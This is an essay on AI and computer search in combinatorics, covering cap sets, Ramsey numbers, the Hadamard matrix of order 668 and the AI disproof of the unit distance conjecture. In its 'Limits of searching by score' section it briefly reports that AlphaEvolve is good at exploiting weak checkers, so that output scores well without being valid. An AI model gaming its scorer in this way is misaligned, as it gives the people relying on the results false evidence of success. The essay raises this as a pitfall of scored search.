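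The *Scientific American* article defends the pessimism about R(6,6) by citing the roughly 10¹⁵⁵⁰ colourings on 102 points, though it accepts that the count isn't everything. The count can't be the main obstacle, because the Pythagorean problem began with 10²³⁵⁵ colourings and was still solved. A better reason for pessimism is that gluing for R(6,6) would need lists of colourings related to R(5,6), which Radziszowski's survey places only between 59 and 85. R(6,6) itself is between 102 and 160. AI systems have recently improved several lower bounds, but finding a better colouring doesn't help with the upper bound. Cremer's colouring for R(6,8), for instance, raised the lower bound from 134 to 135 but left the upper bound at 423.

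### Proofs that explain very little

An exhaustive proof with a checked certificate leaves very little doubt about its result, but it often doesn't extend to the next case. Heule and colleagues conjecture that a limit like 7,825 exists for any number of classes, but their computation doesn't prove this even for three.

The older complaint is that such proofs aren't proper mathematics. Critics of the 1976 proof of the four colour theorem called the use of computers anything from "unnatural" to "unreliable", according to *Context-Free Language Theory Formalization* (2015). Georges Gonthier addressed the charge of unreliability in 2005 by writing a version of about 60,000 lines and 2,500 lemmas that the proof checker Coq could verify completely. But a formal check doesn't make a proof easier to understand. Heule and colleagues themselves say that a SAT solver's output is, to a human reader,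 "a giant heap of random information". In the Pythagorean problem, it's easy to see why 7,825 fails once four other numbers have fixed classes, but the computation is the only known reason that those four are fixed.

One reply is that a better proof may not exist. Some true statements have only very long proofs, and Heule and colleagues ask whether their huge division into cases is the best possible. They suggest that their conjecture for any number of classes could be true but unprovable from the usual axioms, because the proofs for particular numbers of classes grow too quickly. This is speculation, and the failure to find a short proof is weak evidence that none exists.

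Exhaustive searches can also produce data for people to work with. Heule listed all 2,447,113,088 good colourings of 1 to 160 with five colours. Some of them read the same forwards and backwards, as do some of the longest good colourings with one, two, three and four colours. The proof for 161 was needed to confirm that this pattern continues to five colours. Whether it holds for every number of colours is an open question.

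The discrepancy problem now has a proof that people can follow. Boris Konev and Alexei Lisitsa's 2014 computation covered only the limit 2. Erdős had conjectured that the sums in any infinite sequence of +1s and −1s exceed every limit, and Terence Tao proved this in 2015 with an argument of ordinary length that doesn't use the computation. Tao's proof doesn't give the exact length at which the limit 2 fails, so that figure, 1,161, still comes from the SAT solver.

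## Searching for programs and patterns instead of single objects

Since 2023, several AI systems have made progress in combinatorics by searching for short descriptions of objects, usually computer programs, and scoring the objects that the descriptions produce. A short description can specify a large object. For example, the strings of eight digits that contain only 0s and 1s form a cap set of 256 points. Three digits add up to zero (with sums wrapping around at 3) only if they are all the same or all different, and three digits chosen from 0 and 1 can't all be different. Three of these strings can therefore add up to zero in every position only if they are identical.

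### FunSearch and the cap set with 512 points

When Google DeepMind published FunSearch in December 2023, the largest known cap set in eight dimensions had 496 points. FunSearch combined a language model with an ordinary program, written by people, that builds cap sets greedily. The builder needs a *priority function*, which gives each string a number. The language model's only job was to write better priority functions. The search worked as follows:

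1. The builder uses the current priority function to give a number to each of the 6,561 strings.
2. It adds the string with the highest number to the set. For any two strings in the set, exactly one third string would make all three add up to zero, so the builder crosses that string off the list. It repeats this step until no strings are left.
3. The number of strings in the finished set is the priority function's score.
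4. A database stores the function with its score. FunSearch picks two high-scoring functions, puts them in a prompt with the better one second, and adds the opening line of a third.
5. The language model writes the rest of the third function, and the builder runs it. FunSearch discards functions that crash or take too long.

FunSearch kept several separate populations of functions so that they wouldn't all become variations on one early success. It periodically replaced the weaker populations with copies of good functions from the others.

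The starting function gave every string the same number, so the builder went through the strings in order. With two digits, it takes 00 and 01, which rule out 02, then 10, which rules out 20 and 22, and then 11, which rules out 12 and 21. The result is the four strings made of 0s and 1s. In eight dimensions, the same process gives the cap set of 256 points described above, so the search started from that score. To beat the record, the language model had to find a function that nearly doubled it.

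After about 2.5 million model calls, FunSearch found a function that produced a set of 512 points. The researchers could read the function and turn it into an explicit description of the set. For example, 128 of the points are strings without zeros whose digits match in at most one of three particular pairs of positions. A list of the 512 strings would have been an equally valid witness but harder to learn from.

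FunSearch also improved the lower bound on how fast the largest cap sets grow with dimension. Writing each string of one cap set in front of each string of another gives a cap set in a higher dimension, and its size is the product of the two sizes. A set of 112 points in six dimensions therefore gives 112² points in twelve dimensions and 112³ in eighteen, a growth rate of 112^(1/6), or about 2.196 per dimension. FunSearch's new set of 512 points in eight dimensions gives a lower rate, 512^(1/8), or about 2.181. But mathematicians had other ways to build large cap sets from an auxiliary object called an admissible set. FunSearch found better admissible sets, which raised the proved lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2202. Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt had proved in 2016 that the rate is at most 2.756, so most of the gap remained.

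### Whether this was brute force

The cap set problem in eight dimensions has about 10¹⁹⁷⁵ possible collections of points, and FunSearch built at most one for each of its 2.5 million model calls. Luck can't explain how it found a cap set of 512 points. Changes of coordinates turn one such set into at most about 10³⁴ others. Even if there were a trillion cap sets of that size unrelated by these changes, 512 points chosen at random would form a cap set less than once in 10⁷³⁰ attempts.

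Searching for programs helped FunSearch because it made good candidates easier to find. Large cap sets often have a lot of symmetry, which a short program can express. And since the builder never adds a forbidden point, every function that runs gives a valid cap set and a useful score. The search space did not get smaller, since an alphabet of 100 symbols gives 10²⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 characters, which is more than the number of collections of points.

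Dean and Naibo count FunSearch as brute force because it generates candidates and tests them. That's true of its outer loop. Liu takes a middle position on such searches. A learned model chooses what to try, which is "a form of intuition" and allows searches that brute force could not finish, but people fix a narrow search space in advance and a program checks every candidate.

DeepMind's tests of a later system, AlphaEvolve, support the view that learned proposals matter. AlphaEvolve did worse when it used only a small language model or could not build on earlier high-scoring programs. Most random edits to a program's text would produce something that doesn't run. One can still call FunSearch brute force in Dean and Naibo's broad sense, but being brute force in that sense is no reason to expect failure when the search space is large.

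People also contributed a great deal. They knew that building cap sets greedily was sensible, and they knew which auxiliary objects would improve the bound for all dimensions. FunSearch only had to find the part of the program they had left blank.

### From AlphaEvolve to general-purpose models

Researchers used machine learning to search for combinatorial objects before FunSearch. In 2021 Adam Zsolt Wagner refuted several conjectures in graph theory by using *reinforcement learning* to train a neural network to build graphs that came closer and closer to being counterexamples. PatternBoost (2024) alternates between improving objects through small changes and training a *transformer*, the kind of neural network used in language models, to produce new starting points that resemble the best results so far.

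AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, could rewrite whole programs instead of one short function. DeepMind tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them, beat it on about 20%, and fell short on the rest. In eleven dimensions, for example, it found an arrangement of 593 equal balls that all touch a central ball of the same size, one more than the previous record.

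Later that year Wagner, Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. *AI and Math State of the Art*, a summary posted on a forum, reports that AlphaEvolve usually arrived at the same construction that already held the record, and that it beat the record several times. For many of these problems, AlphaEvolve rewrote a search program, which ran for a fixed time and was scored on the best object it found. A single model call could therefore lead to millions of tests. For others, the program had to build an object of any requested size, and AlphaEvolve scored it on several sizes. This second approach favours general rules, which a person or another AI system can then try to prove.

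Neither set of figures is a success rate for open problems in general, because people chose problems with a numerical score. Many of the records may also have already been the best possible, in which case no system could do more than match them.

In March 2026 Ansh Nagda, Prabhakar Raghavan and Abhradeep Thakurta used AlphaEvolve to raise the lower bounds for five Ramsey numbers by one each. For instance, they raised the bound for R(3,13) from 60 to 61, which required colouring the 1,770 edges among 60 points red and blue with no red triangle and no group of thirteen points joined entirely in blue. There are about 10⁵³³ ways to colour those edges. If R(5,5) is exactly 43, as most specialists believe, no search of this kind can improve its lower bound.

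General-purpose models have also found constructions without a purpose-built system like AlphaEvolve. In 2019, Will Brian and Paul Larson published a conjecture about *hypergraphs*, which are like graphs except that an edge can join more than two points. They tried several times to prove it. According to AI Beat's *When an AI writes the math paper* (2026), the task was to construct large hypergraphs that avoid a certain property, which would improve the lower bounds on a sequence the two had studied. GPT-5.4 Pro succeeded with prompts from Kevin Barreto and Liam Price. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* announced this as the first AI solution to a problem in its collection of open research problems. Epoch AI removed the problem in July 2026, having decided in hindsight that it wasn't notable enough.

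A pattern can be worth much more than a single object because it can cover infinitely many cases. Jin, Ke and Sui (2026) mention in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* that in early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 found a general construction for an open problem about splitting a network into cycles that each visit every point once. Donald Knuth, the computer scientist who had posed the problem, then proved that the construction works for every odd size, which tests of individual sizes had only made plausible.

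### The Hadamard matrix of order 668

Mathematicians knew patterns for constructing Hadamard matrices long before computers existed. *Constructing Hadamard matrices* (Cook, 2026) explains two of them. James Joseph Sylvester's method combines Hadamard matrices of orders a and b into one of order ab. It replaces each entry of the first matrix with a copy of the second, reversing the copy's signs wherever the entry is −1. Raymond Paley's method gives matrices of order q + 1 or 2(q + 1) for suitable prime powers q.

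Neither method gives a matrix of order 668. The only ways to split 668 into two smaller factors are 2 × 334 and 4 × 167, and there are no Hadamard matrices of order 334 or 167 because every order above 2 must be a multiple of four. For Paley's method, q would have to be 667 = 23 × 29 or 333 = 9 × 37, and neither is a power of a prime.

A table with 668 rows and columns has 446,224 entries, so there are 2⁴⁴⁶²²⁴ ways to fill it with +1s and −1s, or about 10¹³⁴³²⁷. To reduce the number of candidates, mathematicians look for matrices made of *circulant* blocks. In a circulant block, each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front, so the first row determines the whole block.

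In 1970 Jean-Marie Goethals and Johan Jacob Seidel published a way to turn four circulant blocks of size m into a Hadamard matrix of order 4m. It works if the first rows of the blocks pass a test. Each row is compared with a copy of itself shifted by s places, and scores +1 for every position where the two agree and −1 for every position where they differ. The four scores must add up to zero for every shift s from 1 to m − 1.

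For example, suppose the first rows are +++, −++, −++ and −++. A shift leaves +++ unchanged, so its total is 3. Shifting −++ by one place gives +−+, which agrees with the original only in the last position, for a total of −1. The four totals add up to 3 − 1 − 1 − 1 = 0, and a shift of two places gives the same result. These twelve signs therefore determine a Hadamard matrix of order 12, which has 144 entries.

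Four blocks of size 167 would leave only 668 signs to choose for order 668, which gives 2⁶⁶⁸, or about 10²⁰¹, candidates. Shifts of s and 167 − s give the same total, so there are 83 conditions. If they were independent, about one candidate in 10¹⁰⁰ would satisfy them all. This rough estimate suggests that there could be around 10¹⁰⁰ solutions, but that a random search would still have virtually no chance of finding one. Hadamard matrices are plentiful at some smaller orders. *Hadamard matrices of order 32* reports exactly 13,710,027 of that order, counting matrices as the same if they differ only by reordering rows and columns or reversing their signs.

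Computers had filled earlier gaps in the same way. In *Discovery of an Hadamard Matrix of Order 92* (1962), Baumert, Golomb and Hall announced a matrix made of four symmetric circulant blocks of size 23. Symmetry leaves 12 signs to choose for each block, or 2⁴⁸ (about 280 trillion) candidates. In 2004, a cluster of sixteen PCs found a matrix of order 428 after 12 hours, according to IPM's *Hadamard matrix of order 428 found* (2004).

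That left 668 as the smallest open order for more than twenty years. In a Hadamard matrix, any two rows agree in as many positions as they disagree. Eliahou (2025), in *A 64-modular Hadamard matrix of order 668*, constructed a matrix in which the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements between any two rows is always a multiple of 64. The previous record, from 2001, was 32.

On 12 August 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a true Hadamard matrix of order 668, along with matrices for the eleven other orders below 2,000 where none had been known. He didn't explain in the announcement how the team had found them. In *Recent progress in the construction of Hadamard matrices*, Egan, Kotsireas and colleagues (2026) verified all twelve and worked out their structure.

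The matrix of order 668 has four circulant blocks of size 166, rather than 167, and a border of four extra rows and columns (4 × 166 + 4 = 668). At every shift, the totals for the four blocks must add up to −4 instead of zero, and the border makes up the difference. Three more of the twelve matrices have the same structure, and five use four circulant blocks without a border. The last three have wider borders and blocks based on a more complicated kind of shift.

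Most of the twelve also repeat signs according to a rule. The matrix of order 1,948 has four blocks of size 487, and the positions in each block's first row can be numbered from 0 to 486. Multiplying a position by any of nine fixed numbers, then taking the remainder after division by 487, gives a position with the same sign. This sorts the 486 positions after the first into 54 groups of nine, so only 55 signs have to be chosen for each block's first row. The rule also reduces the number of conditions from 243 to 27.

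| Order | Structure | Signs to choose | Search space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | Four symmetric circulant blocks of size 23 | 48 | about 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| 668 | None | 446,224 | about 10¹³⁴³²⁷ |
| 668 | Four circulant blocks of size 167 | 668 | about 10²⁰¹ |
| 668 | Four circulant blocks of size 166 and a border (the one found) | 664 | about 10²⁰⁰ |
| 1,948 | Four circulant blocks of size 487 with repeated signs (the one found) | 220 | about 10⁶⁶ |

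A matrix almost three times as large can therefore have a far smaller search space. But a restricted search can fail even when solutions exist, because they may all lack the assumed structure. Egan and colleagues point out that Hadamard matrices of order 140 exist, but no four symmetric circulant blocks of size 35 produce one.

Even 10⁶⁶ candidates are far too many to test one by one, so the team must have directed the search somehow. In the five matrices without borders, the signs in the rows are spread unusually evenly across different frequencies. Egan and colleagues estimate that at most one solution in 2⁵⁷ would have such an even spread by chance, which suggests that the team searched only among such rows. For order 668, Egan and colleagues found no evidence of this restriction or of repeated signs.

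It's also unclear how much of the work Claude did. *New Hadamard matrices* (Nechita, 2026) quotes Alpöge describing the project as "weekend fun w @tehwalris, Saul Reynolds-Haertle, and of course claude". Claude may have suggested the structure, invented the search method, or just written fast code for ideas that people already had. Each would imply something very different about what AI can do. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page lists the problem as solved by AI, a label that requires the core ideas to be unambiguously the AI's. Epoch AI called the label provisional and said it would change it if the team reported that people had contributed significantly to those ideas.

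Nechita didn't mind that the result appeared as a post on X, since anyone can check a matrix with about 20 lines of code. He was more sympathetic to the complaint that a giant table of signs explains almost nothing. Egan and colleagues did learn something from the tables, though, and turned the structure of the three matrices with wider borders into a general theorem. They used it to construct matrices of orders 5,788 and 8,476. Claude wrote the programs for both.

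In total they found matrices for 16 more orders up to 10,000, while other people settled another 22. Thirteen of those 22 needed no new search, because an existing theorem constructs the matrices from known matrices and sequences. By October 2026, 95 orders up to 10,000 were still open, and the smallest was 2,396.

Transformers can help with these searches too. In *Generating Hadamard matrices with transformers*, Williamson, Yacobi and Zinn-Justin (2026) used PatternBoost to find large numbers of Hadamard matrices of orders between 100 and 250. In some of the harder cases, it succeeded where making small changes to random starting points had failed. Hadamard matrices of all these orders were already known, so the experiment tested the method but didn't settle any open case.

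### Limits of searching by score

All these systems depend on a score that a program can calculate, and a mistake in the scoring program can ruin the search. *AI and Math State of the Art* describes AlphaEvolve as "extremely good at locating exploits" in weak checkers. Suppose a program scores colourings on 43 points by testing a fixed sample of the groups of five points. The search could produce a colouring that avoids one-colour groups in the sample but has many elsewhere. Checking every group would fix this problem.

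For other questions, it is hard to write a good checker. Epoch AI removed two problems from its collection in July 2026 because its checkers might not have recognised correct solutions. It later dropped a third, which asked for a counterexample, because it was no longer confident that there was one small enough for the checker.

A perfect checker can't show that a construction is the best possible. FunSearch's cap set proves that the maximum in eight dimensions is at least 512, but its score doesn't show whether 513 is possible. An upper bound follows from Aaron Potechin's 2008 proof that a cap set in six dimensions has at most 112 points. The points of an eight-dimensional cap set can be split into nine groups by their first two digits, and removing those digits turns each group into a six-dimensional cap set. So a cap set in eight dimensions has at most 9 × 112 = 1,008 points. This bound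 is weak, but it rules out every larger set without checking them individually.

If a single circulant block could be a Hadamard matrix, there would be no need to combine four. Herbert Ryser conjectured in 1963 that no circulant Hadamard matrix has order above 4. A search for examples could not have proved this, because the conjecture covers infinitely many orders. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof written by one of its models, with the main theorem checked in Lean.

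## The unit distance disproof and the search through ideas

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve could improve their objects step by step because a program scored every attempt. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which could not have been settled by scoring individual objects. The disproof led Gowers to suggest measuring a search by the hints an expert would need rather than by the number of candidates.

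### Points at distance 1

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. Points spaced evenly along a line give n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by using a longer distance within the grid. Since 5 = 1² + 2², most grid points have eight others at distance √5, which makes about 4n pairs. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √5 turns these into unit distances. The number 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways (1 + 64 and 16 + 49), so most points have 16 others at distance √65. For 1,105 = 5 × 13 × 17, most points have 32 others at distance √1,105.

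With the best choice of distance, a grid of n points has about n^(1 + c/log log n) unit distances, where c can be arbitrarily close to log 2 (about 0.69). All logarithms here are natural. The exponent falls very slowly towards 1 as n grows, and is about 1.13 for 10¹⁰⁰ points and 1.09 for 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

A first upper bound is easy to prove. Two circles of radius 1 cross in at most two places, so any two points have at most two neighbours (points at distance 1) in common. If every point has k neighbours, there are about nk²/2 ways to pick a point and two of its neighbours. There are about n²/2 pairs of points, and each pair can come up at most twice, so k is at most about √(2n). The number of unit distances therefore can't grow faster than n^(3/2).

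In 1984 Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter reduced this to a constant times n^(4/3), and nobody has lowered the exponent since. Terence Tao explains one reason in *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), a post on his blog What's new. If neighbours are defined with a parabola instead of the unit circle, some sets of points reach n^(4/3), so any better bound would have to use a property of circles that parabolas lack.

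Erdős believed that the grid was essentially the best possible. He conjectured that the maximum is n^(1 + o(1)), which means that for any fixed c above 1, such as 1.001, every sufficiently large set of n points has fewer than n^c unit distances. He offered $300 for a proof or disproof in 1982 and later raised the prize to $500. Most experts seem to have agreed with him. Mathematicians had also found some evidence for the conjecture by showing that it holds, in a certain sense, for most other ways of measuring distance in the plane.

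### How the disproof works

OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its internal models, a general-purpose reasoning model with no special training for mathematics, had disproved the conjecture. OpenAI had been testing the model on a collection of Erdős's problems. Sawin (2026) reports in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* that Lijie Chen ran the model, and that Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the proof. Nine outside mathematicians then published a shorter version of the proof with their own comments, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). They report that the model produced the mathematics in one go, and that people then improved the presentation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

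The proof extends Erdős's grid. Each grid point corresponds to a *Gaussian integer*, a number a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. In the Gaussian integers, 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 as (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). The factors in each pair are *conjugates*, which differ only in the sign of i. Multiplying one factor from each pair gives a point at distance √65 from zero. For example, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i. The four possible products and their quarter turns about zero give all 16 points at that distance.

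Multiplying the squared distance by a new prime that is one more than a multiple of four doubles the number of grid points at that distance from a given point. But including a prime p also makes the distance √p times longer, so the grid needs about p times as many points. The hundredth such prime is over 1,000, so each doubling requires the grid to grow by a larger factor than the one before. Using the same prime twice helps less, since going from √5 to √25 only raises the number of neighbours from 8 to 12.

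The same prime can have more factors in a larger number system. A *number field* is a system of numbers built from the fractions by including solutions of polynomial equations, and its *degree* is the number of fractions needed to specify one of its numbers. The field containing the Gaussian integers has degree 2. Including √3 gives numbers of the form a + bi + c√3 + di√3, so the degree is 4. In this field 13 splits into four factors, which form two conjugate pairs. Multiplying one factor from each pair gives four numbers at distance √13 from zero: 3 + 2i and 3 − 2i, as before, and two new ones, (7 + i√3)/2 and (7 − i√3)/2.

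The drawback is that each point now has four coordinates instead of two, so the set needs roughly 13² points where the Gaussian integers needed 13. In a field of degree 2d where 13 splits into d conjugate pairs, there would be 2ᵈ choices for about 13ᵈ points. Since 2ᵈ is the 0.27th power of 13ᵈ, this would give about n^1.27 unit distances however large d was. The primes would no longer have to grow, so the exponent would not fall towards 1.

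That calculation is too optimistic. In most number fields, numbers don't factor uniquely, and many of the expected factors don't exist as numbers. Mathematicians work instead with substitutes called *ideals*, which fall into a finite number h of classes. Dividing one ideal by another in the same class gives an actual number. At least one class contains at least 1/h of all the products, so using only those loses only a factor of h. The whole numbers of a field can also be spread too thinly. Both losses depend on a quantity called the discriminant, and in most sequences of fields they grow too quickly.

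Golod and Shafarevich found infinite sequences of number fields in which these quantities grow only like a fixed number to the power d. Number theorists already knew how to make chosen primes split completely in every field of such a sequence. The model's proof used several primes so that the number of choices would outgrow these quantities. After reading it, Sawin noticed that a high power of a single prime is enough. Alon and colleagues use the prime 101.

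The rest of the construction turns these choices into points in the plane:

1. Dividing a number by its conjugate gives a number at distance exactly 1 from zero. For instance, (2 + i)/(2 − i) = (3 + 4i)/5. The choices above therefore give exponentially many numbers of absolute value 1. Call these the steps.
2. Every number in the field has d versions, which come from swapping roots of the defining equations. One version of 1 + √3 is 1 − √3. Plotting all d versions together turns each number into a point in a space of 2d dimensions, and the numbers the construction uses form a regular lattice there.
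3. Take all the lattice points whose d versions all lie within some distance R of a chosen centre. A step has absolute value 1 in every version, so if R is large, adding it to a point usually leads to another point in the set.
4. Keep only the first version of each number, which is a point in the plane. Different numbers stay different, and two that differ by a step are now exactly 1 apart.

The original proof didn't calculate the exponent. In the version by Alon and colleagues, it is about 1 + 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸. It is this close to 1 because they were aiming for a short proof and raised 101 to a power of about 10¹⁸ to be sure of outweighing the losses. Sawin tightened every step and reached 1.014114. By early July the best known exponent was about 1.0358, according to Tao, while the upper bound was still 4/3.

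### Why searching through point sets would have failed

The conjecture is only about what happens once n is large enough, so no single set of points could have disproved it. A disproof needs infinitely many sets and a proof that they all have enough unit distances. The result, usually called a counterexample, is therefore an argument about an infinite family rather than a single set that a program could check.

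A search for small examples wouldn't have helped much either. Ignoring constants, n^1.014114 overtakes Erdős's grid only when 0.69/log log n falls below 0.014114, which happens when n has about 10²¹ digits. With the exponent of 1.0358, n still needs about 10⁸ digits. These figures compare what the theorems guarantee, and other sets may well beat the grid at smaller n. But the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so no computer could store even one set large enough for these guarantees to beat the grid.

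Even a mathematician exploring number fields by hand would have met a similar difficulty. Sawin points out that the natural generalisation is to replace the Gaussian integers with one other field and let the distance grow. Every choice of field gives Erdős's bound again, and fields of higher degree do no better than fields of lower degree, so nothing suggests trying a whole sequence of fields. Partial progress brought no visible reward, which made the problem a little like guessing a random key.

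### What the model tried

OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem* describes the model's reasoning in more than 50 pages. It is a rewritten summary, so it may make the search look tidier than it was. The model first checked whether a simple trick could beat the grid. Combining separate copies of a good set doesn't help, because it multiplies the points and the unit distances by the same factor. Another idea was to take d arrows of length 1 in different directions and use every point reached by adding some of them together. This gives 2ᵈ points, each with d neighbours at distance 1, for a total of ½n log₂ n unit distances. With 1,024 points the total is 5,120, but for large n it is far fewer than the grid has.

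Many other approaches failed for more interesting reasons. In finite number systems, where arithmetic wraps around, the same equation for distance gives about n^(3/2) unit-distance pairs. The model ruled out moving these examples to the ordinary plane because they would break the n^(4/3) upper bound. It also tried to prove the conjecture using the rigidity of frameworks, cycles of unit steps and methods from the related problem of distinct distances, but none of these gave a strong enough bound.

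The model considered number fields repeatedly before finding a way to make them work. One version used a different source of numbers with absolute value 1, and a rough count suggested there were plenty of them. The model then found a flaw in the count, which assumed that these numbers were spread out fairly evenly. They could be so unevenly spread that hardly any were small enough to use.

The turning point came when the model assumed, "optimistically", that a fixed prime splits completely into factors that are actual numbers in fields of growing degree. It compared the 2ᵈ choices with the pᵈ points and found that p = 5 would give an exponent above the known upper bound of 4/3. So the idea had to fail for small primes, but a larger prime could still refute the conjecture.

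The model then worked on the missing factors for many pages. It first counted only products that were actual numbers, and later found that any class containing enough products would work. It also found that the order of the choices mattered. If the primes are chosen first and a field is then built in which they split, the losses outgrow the gain. If the field is chosen first, the primes that split in it may be enormous, but this only moves the final exponent closer to 1, and it stays above 1.

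Most of the model's attempts failed, but its search wasn't brute force in any ordinary sense. The model often rejected a whole family of constructions with a short estimate, which is a kind of pruning. Shankar, a number theorist who read the reasoning, observed that the model moved through ideas quickly until it reached the crucial one, and then worked quite methodically. Most of the reasoning was about finding a counterexample, although most experts believed there wasn't one.

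### Measuring a proof by its hints

Gowers has long been interested in how people find proofs without big searches, and he used his part of the companion paper to ask how hard this proof was to find. He and three colleagues had been discussing an informal measure of a proof's difficulty called *hint length*, the number of bits in the shortest set of hints from which experts could reconstruct the proof. Choosing one hint from a list of 64 equally likely hints takes six bits, since 2⁶ = 64.

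Experts can always do without a hint of k bits by trying all 2ᵏ possibilities. Gowers therefore suggests that the difficulty is something like 2ᵏ + t, where t is the time needed to reconstruct the proof from the right hint. The first term is about a million when k = 20 and about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ when k = 60. If a thousand copies of a model each took an hour to test a hint, they could test all the 20-bit hints in about six weeks, but the 60-bit hints would take about 130 billion years.

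Gowers's first hint for the unit distance problem is to look for a counterexample. This hint is surprising, so it is worth more than the one bit needed to choose between two equally likely options. An expert who thought the conjecture had a 1 in 32 chance of being false would gain five bits from it. Gowers had thought about the problem a little and had never considered trying to disprove it.

His second hint is to generalise the best known construction, which is standard advice and so has a short code. He thinks it would lead an expert quite quickly from Gaussian integers to other number fields. The third hint, from Sawin, is to let the degree of the fields increase while using only primes of bounded size. Sawin thought this would have helped a lot, though probably not enough to make the rest an exercise.

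If these hints took five, six and nine bits, which are made-up but plausible lengths, they would total 20 bits. Nobody has measured the real total, but Gowers believes it is fairly small because many of the ideas were already in the literature. Specifying one page of text out of 10⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible pages takes about 20,000 bits, but an expert, or a model with similar knowledge, can fill in almost all of them.

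Gowers contrasts this with a theorem of Larry Guth and Nets Katz about another of Erdős's problems. They proved that n points always determine at least about n/log n different distances, which is close to the number in a square grid. Their proof brought in several surprising ideas that had no obvious connection to the problem. Gowers suspects, though he calls this wild speculation, that experts would have needed a much longer set of hints to find that proof.

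The search-space objection can be restated as a claim about ideas, where the candidates are sequences of hints and their number doubles with each added bit. On this version, AI can solve problems whose solutions need short hints but will fail when the hints are long, since a thousand times more computing power would let a search cover hints only about ten bits longer. This is much more plausible than the original objection, because it doesn't depend on how many point sets or proofs there are.

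The parity objection still applies, since the number of possible hints grows just as fast for people. People would have an advantage only if AI explored these hints much less efficiently. Gowers sees no obvious sign of this in the model's reasoning, although he allows that a lot of extra thought may lie behind each step. He also points out that proofs with long hints are very hard for people to find. Even if AI never found such proofs, he thinks people would struggle to compete with it at solving problems.

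The measure has several defects, most of which Gowers admits. The formula 2ᵏ + t leaves out the time spent following up wrong hints, which is why the calculation above, with an hour for every hint, comes closer to 2ᵏ × t. Some hints are short but very surprising, so their length understates their value unless it is corrected for surprise. The answer also depends on which experts are chosen, how motivated they are and how long they will work. People can write the hints only after seeing the proof, when it is hard to remember which wrong turns once looked just as promising. For now, hint length is useful for thinking about difficulty, but nobody can use it to predict which open problem AI will solve next.

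### What the experts made of it

Noga Alon, a leading combinatorialist, called the disproof an outstanding achievement. He believes that every mathematician working in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem, and that the model succeeded where many excellent researchers had failed. Gowers would have recommended the paper without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most prestigious mathematics journals. Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI had asked to check the proof, said it was the first result AI had produced autonomously that he found exciting in itself.

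Thomas Bloom, who had included the problem in a list of "Top 10 Erdős Problems" on 16 April, was more measured. He had written the list to correct people who had concluded, from earlier AI solutions to easier problems, that all of Erdős's problems were trivial. He expected AI to make progress on a couple of the ten eventually, but not within about a month. He was less surprised when he learned that the result was a construction, and less still when he saw that it was a natural, though highly non-trivial, extension of Erdős's own. A proof of the conjecture would probably have needed powerful new geometric tools, which the disproof did not supply.

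Gowers had a similar reaction. He spent an evening mistakenly believing that AI had proved the conjecture, and thought it might soon be all over for mathematicians. He was relieved to learn that it was a disproof, since he could imagine a machine finding one by trying many things and getting lucky. He didn't claim that this had happened, and AI proofs of general statements have since made the distinction between proof and disproof less reassuring.

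Bloom thinks people missed the construction because four unlikely things had to come together. A good mathematician had to spend a lot of time on the problem and seriously try to disprove it, against Erdős's often-repeated opinion. The same person had to believe that other number fields were worth a long investigation and know enough of the relevant theory to see that existing theorems would complete the argument. Litt gives much the same explanation and finds it uncomfortable, because if people missed the answer by settling on the wrong belief or specialising too narrowly, then the way mathematicians organise their work has made them miss good results. He also notes that AI systems have had their best results by going through whole lists of problems.

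Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist, had looked for a counterexample of this kind using families of fields whose degree stays bounded, but made no progress. He also considered letting the degree increase, but describes that as "a very scary dynamic" that often leads nowhere. There are many ways to set up such a construction, and it takes a long time to work out whether any of them succeeds. He suggests that AI may have an advantage because it can keep exploring difficult territory for longer without getting overwhelmed.

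In the unit distance problem, good judgement led people away from the answer, though the search-space objection rests on people having better judgement than machines. Erdős's confidence, the failure of fixed fields and Tsimerman's sense of what usually works were all reasonable grounds for looking elsewhere. The model had much of the same knowledge but could spend the effort to pursue an unlikely idea.

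Melanie Matchett Wood, also a number theorist, doubts that the result shows AI doing something experts couldn't. She believes a group with the same expertise as the paper's nine authors would have found a counterexample if they had been asked to look for one and had spent as long on it as the authors spent studying the model's proof. She may well be right, but nobody can test this now. Tsimerman's attempt is weak evidence against it, since he was one person and worked on the problem only briefly. Asking the group for a counterexample would also have given them the first of Gowers's hints, and picking number theorists would have given away part of the second. Wood herself says nobody had any particular reason to gather such a group before the model produced its proof.

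Wood also warns that one success doesn't show how often AI's claimed proofs are wrong, and she is concerned that the model's paper doesn't properly credit closely related earlier work. Mathematicians would normally assume that a person who cited nothing had found the ideas independently, but a model has in some sense seen the whole literature. Shankar, by contrast, calls the proof extremely ingenious and thinks it shows that current AI can have original ideas and carry them through. Both could be right, since the individual tools were known but nobody had combined them to solve this problem.

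### A second construction and another fallen conjecture

Soon after the announcement, Anthropic employees said their company's model Claude Mythos could solve the problem too. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem* describes how isolated copies of the model received the problem and developed possible approaches. One copy then summarised these approaches and passed them to other copies, which continued independently. The model often took a different route from OpenAI's, and the Anthropic engineer Sholto Douglas called its proof "cute" and "simple".

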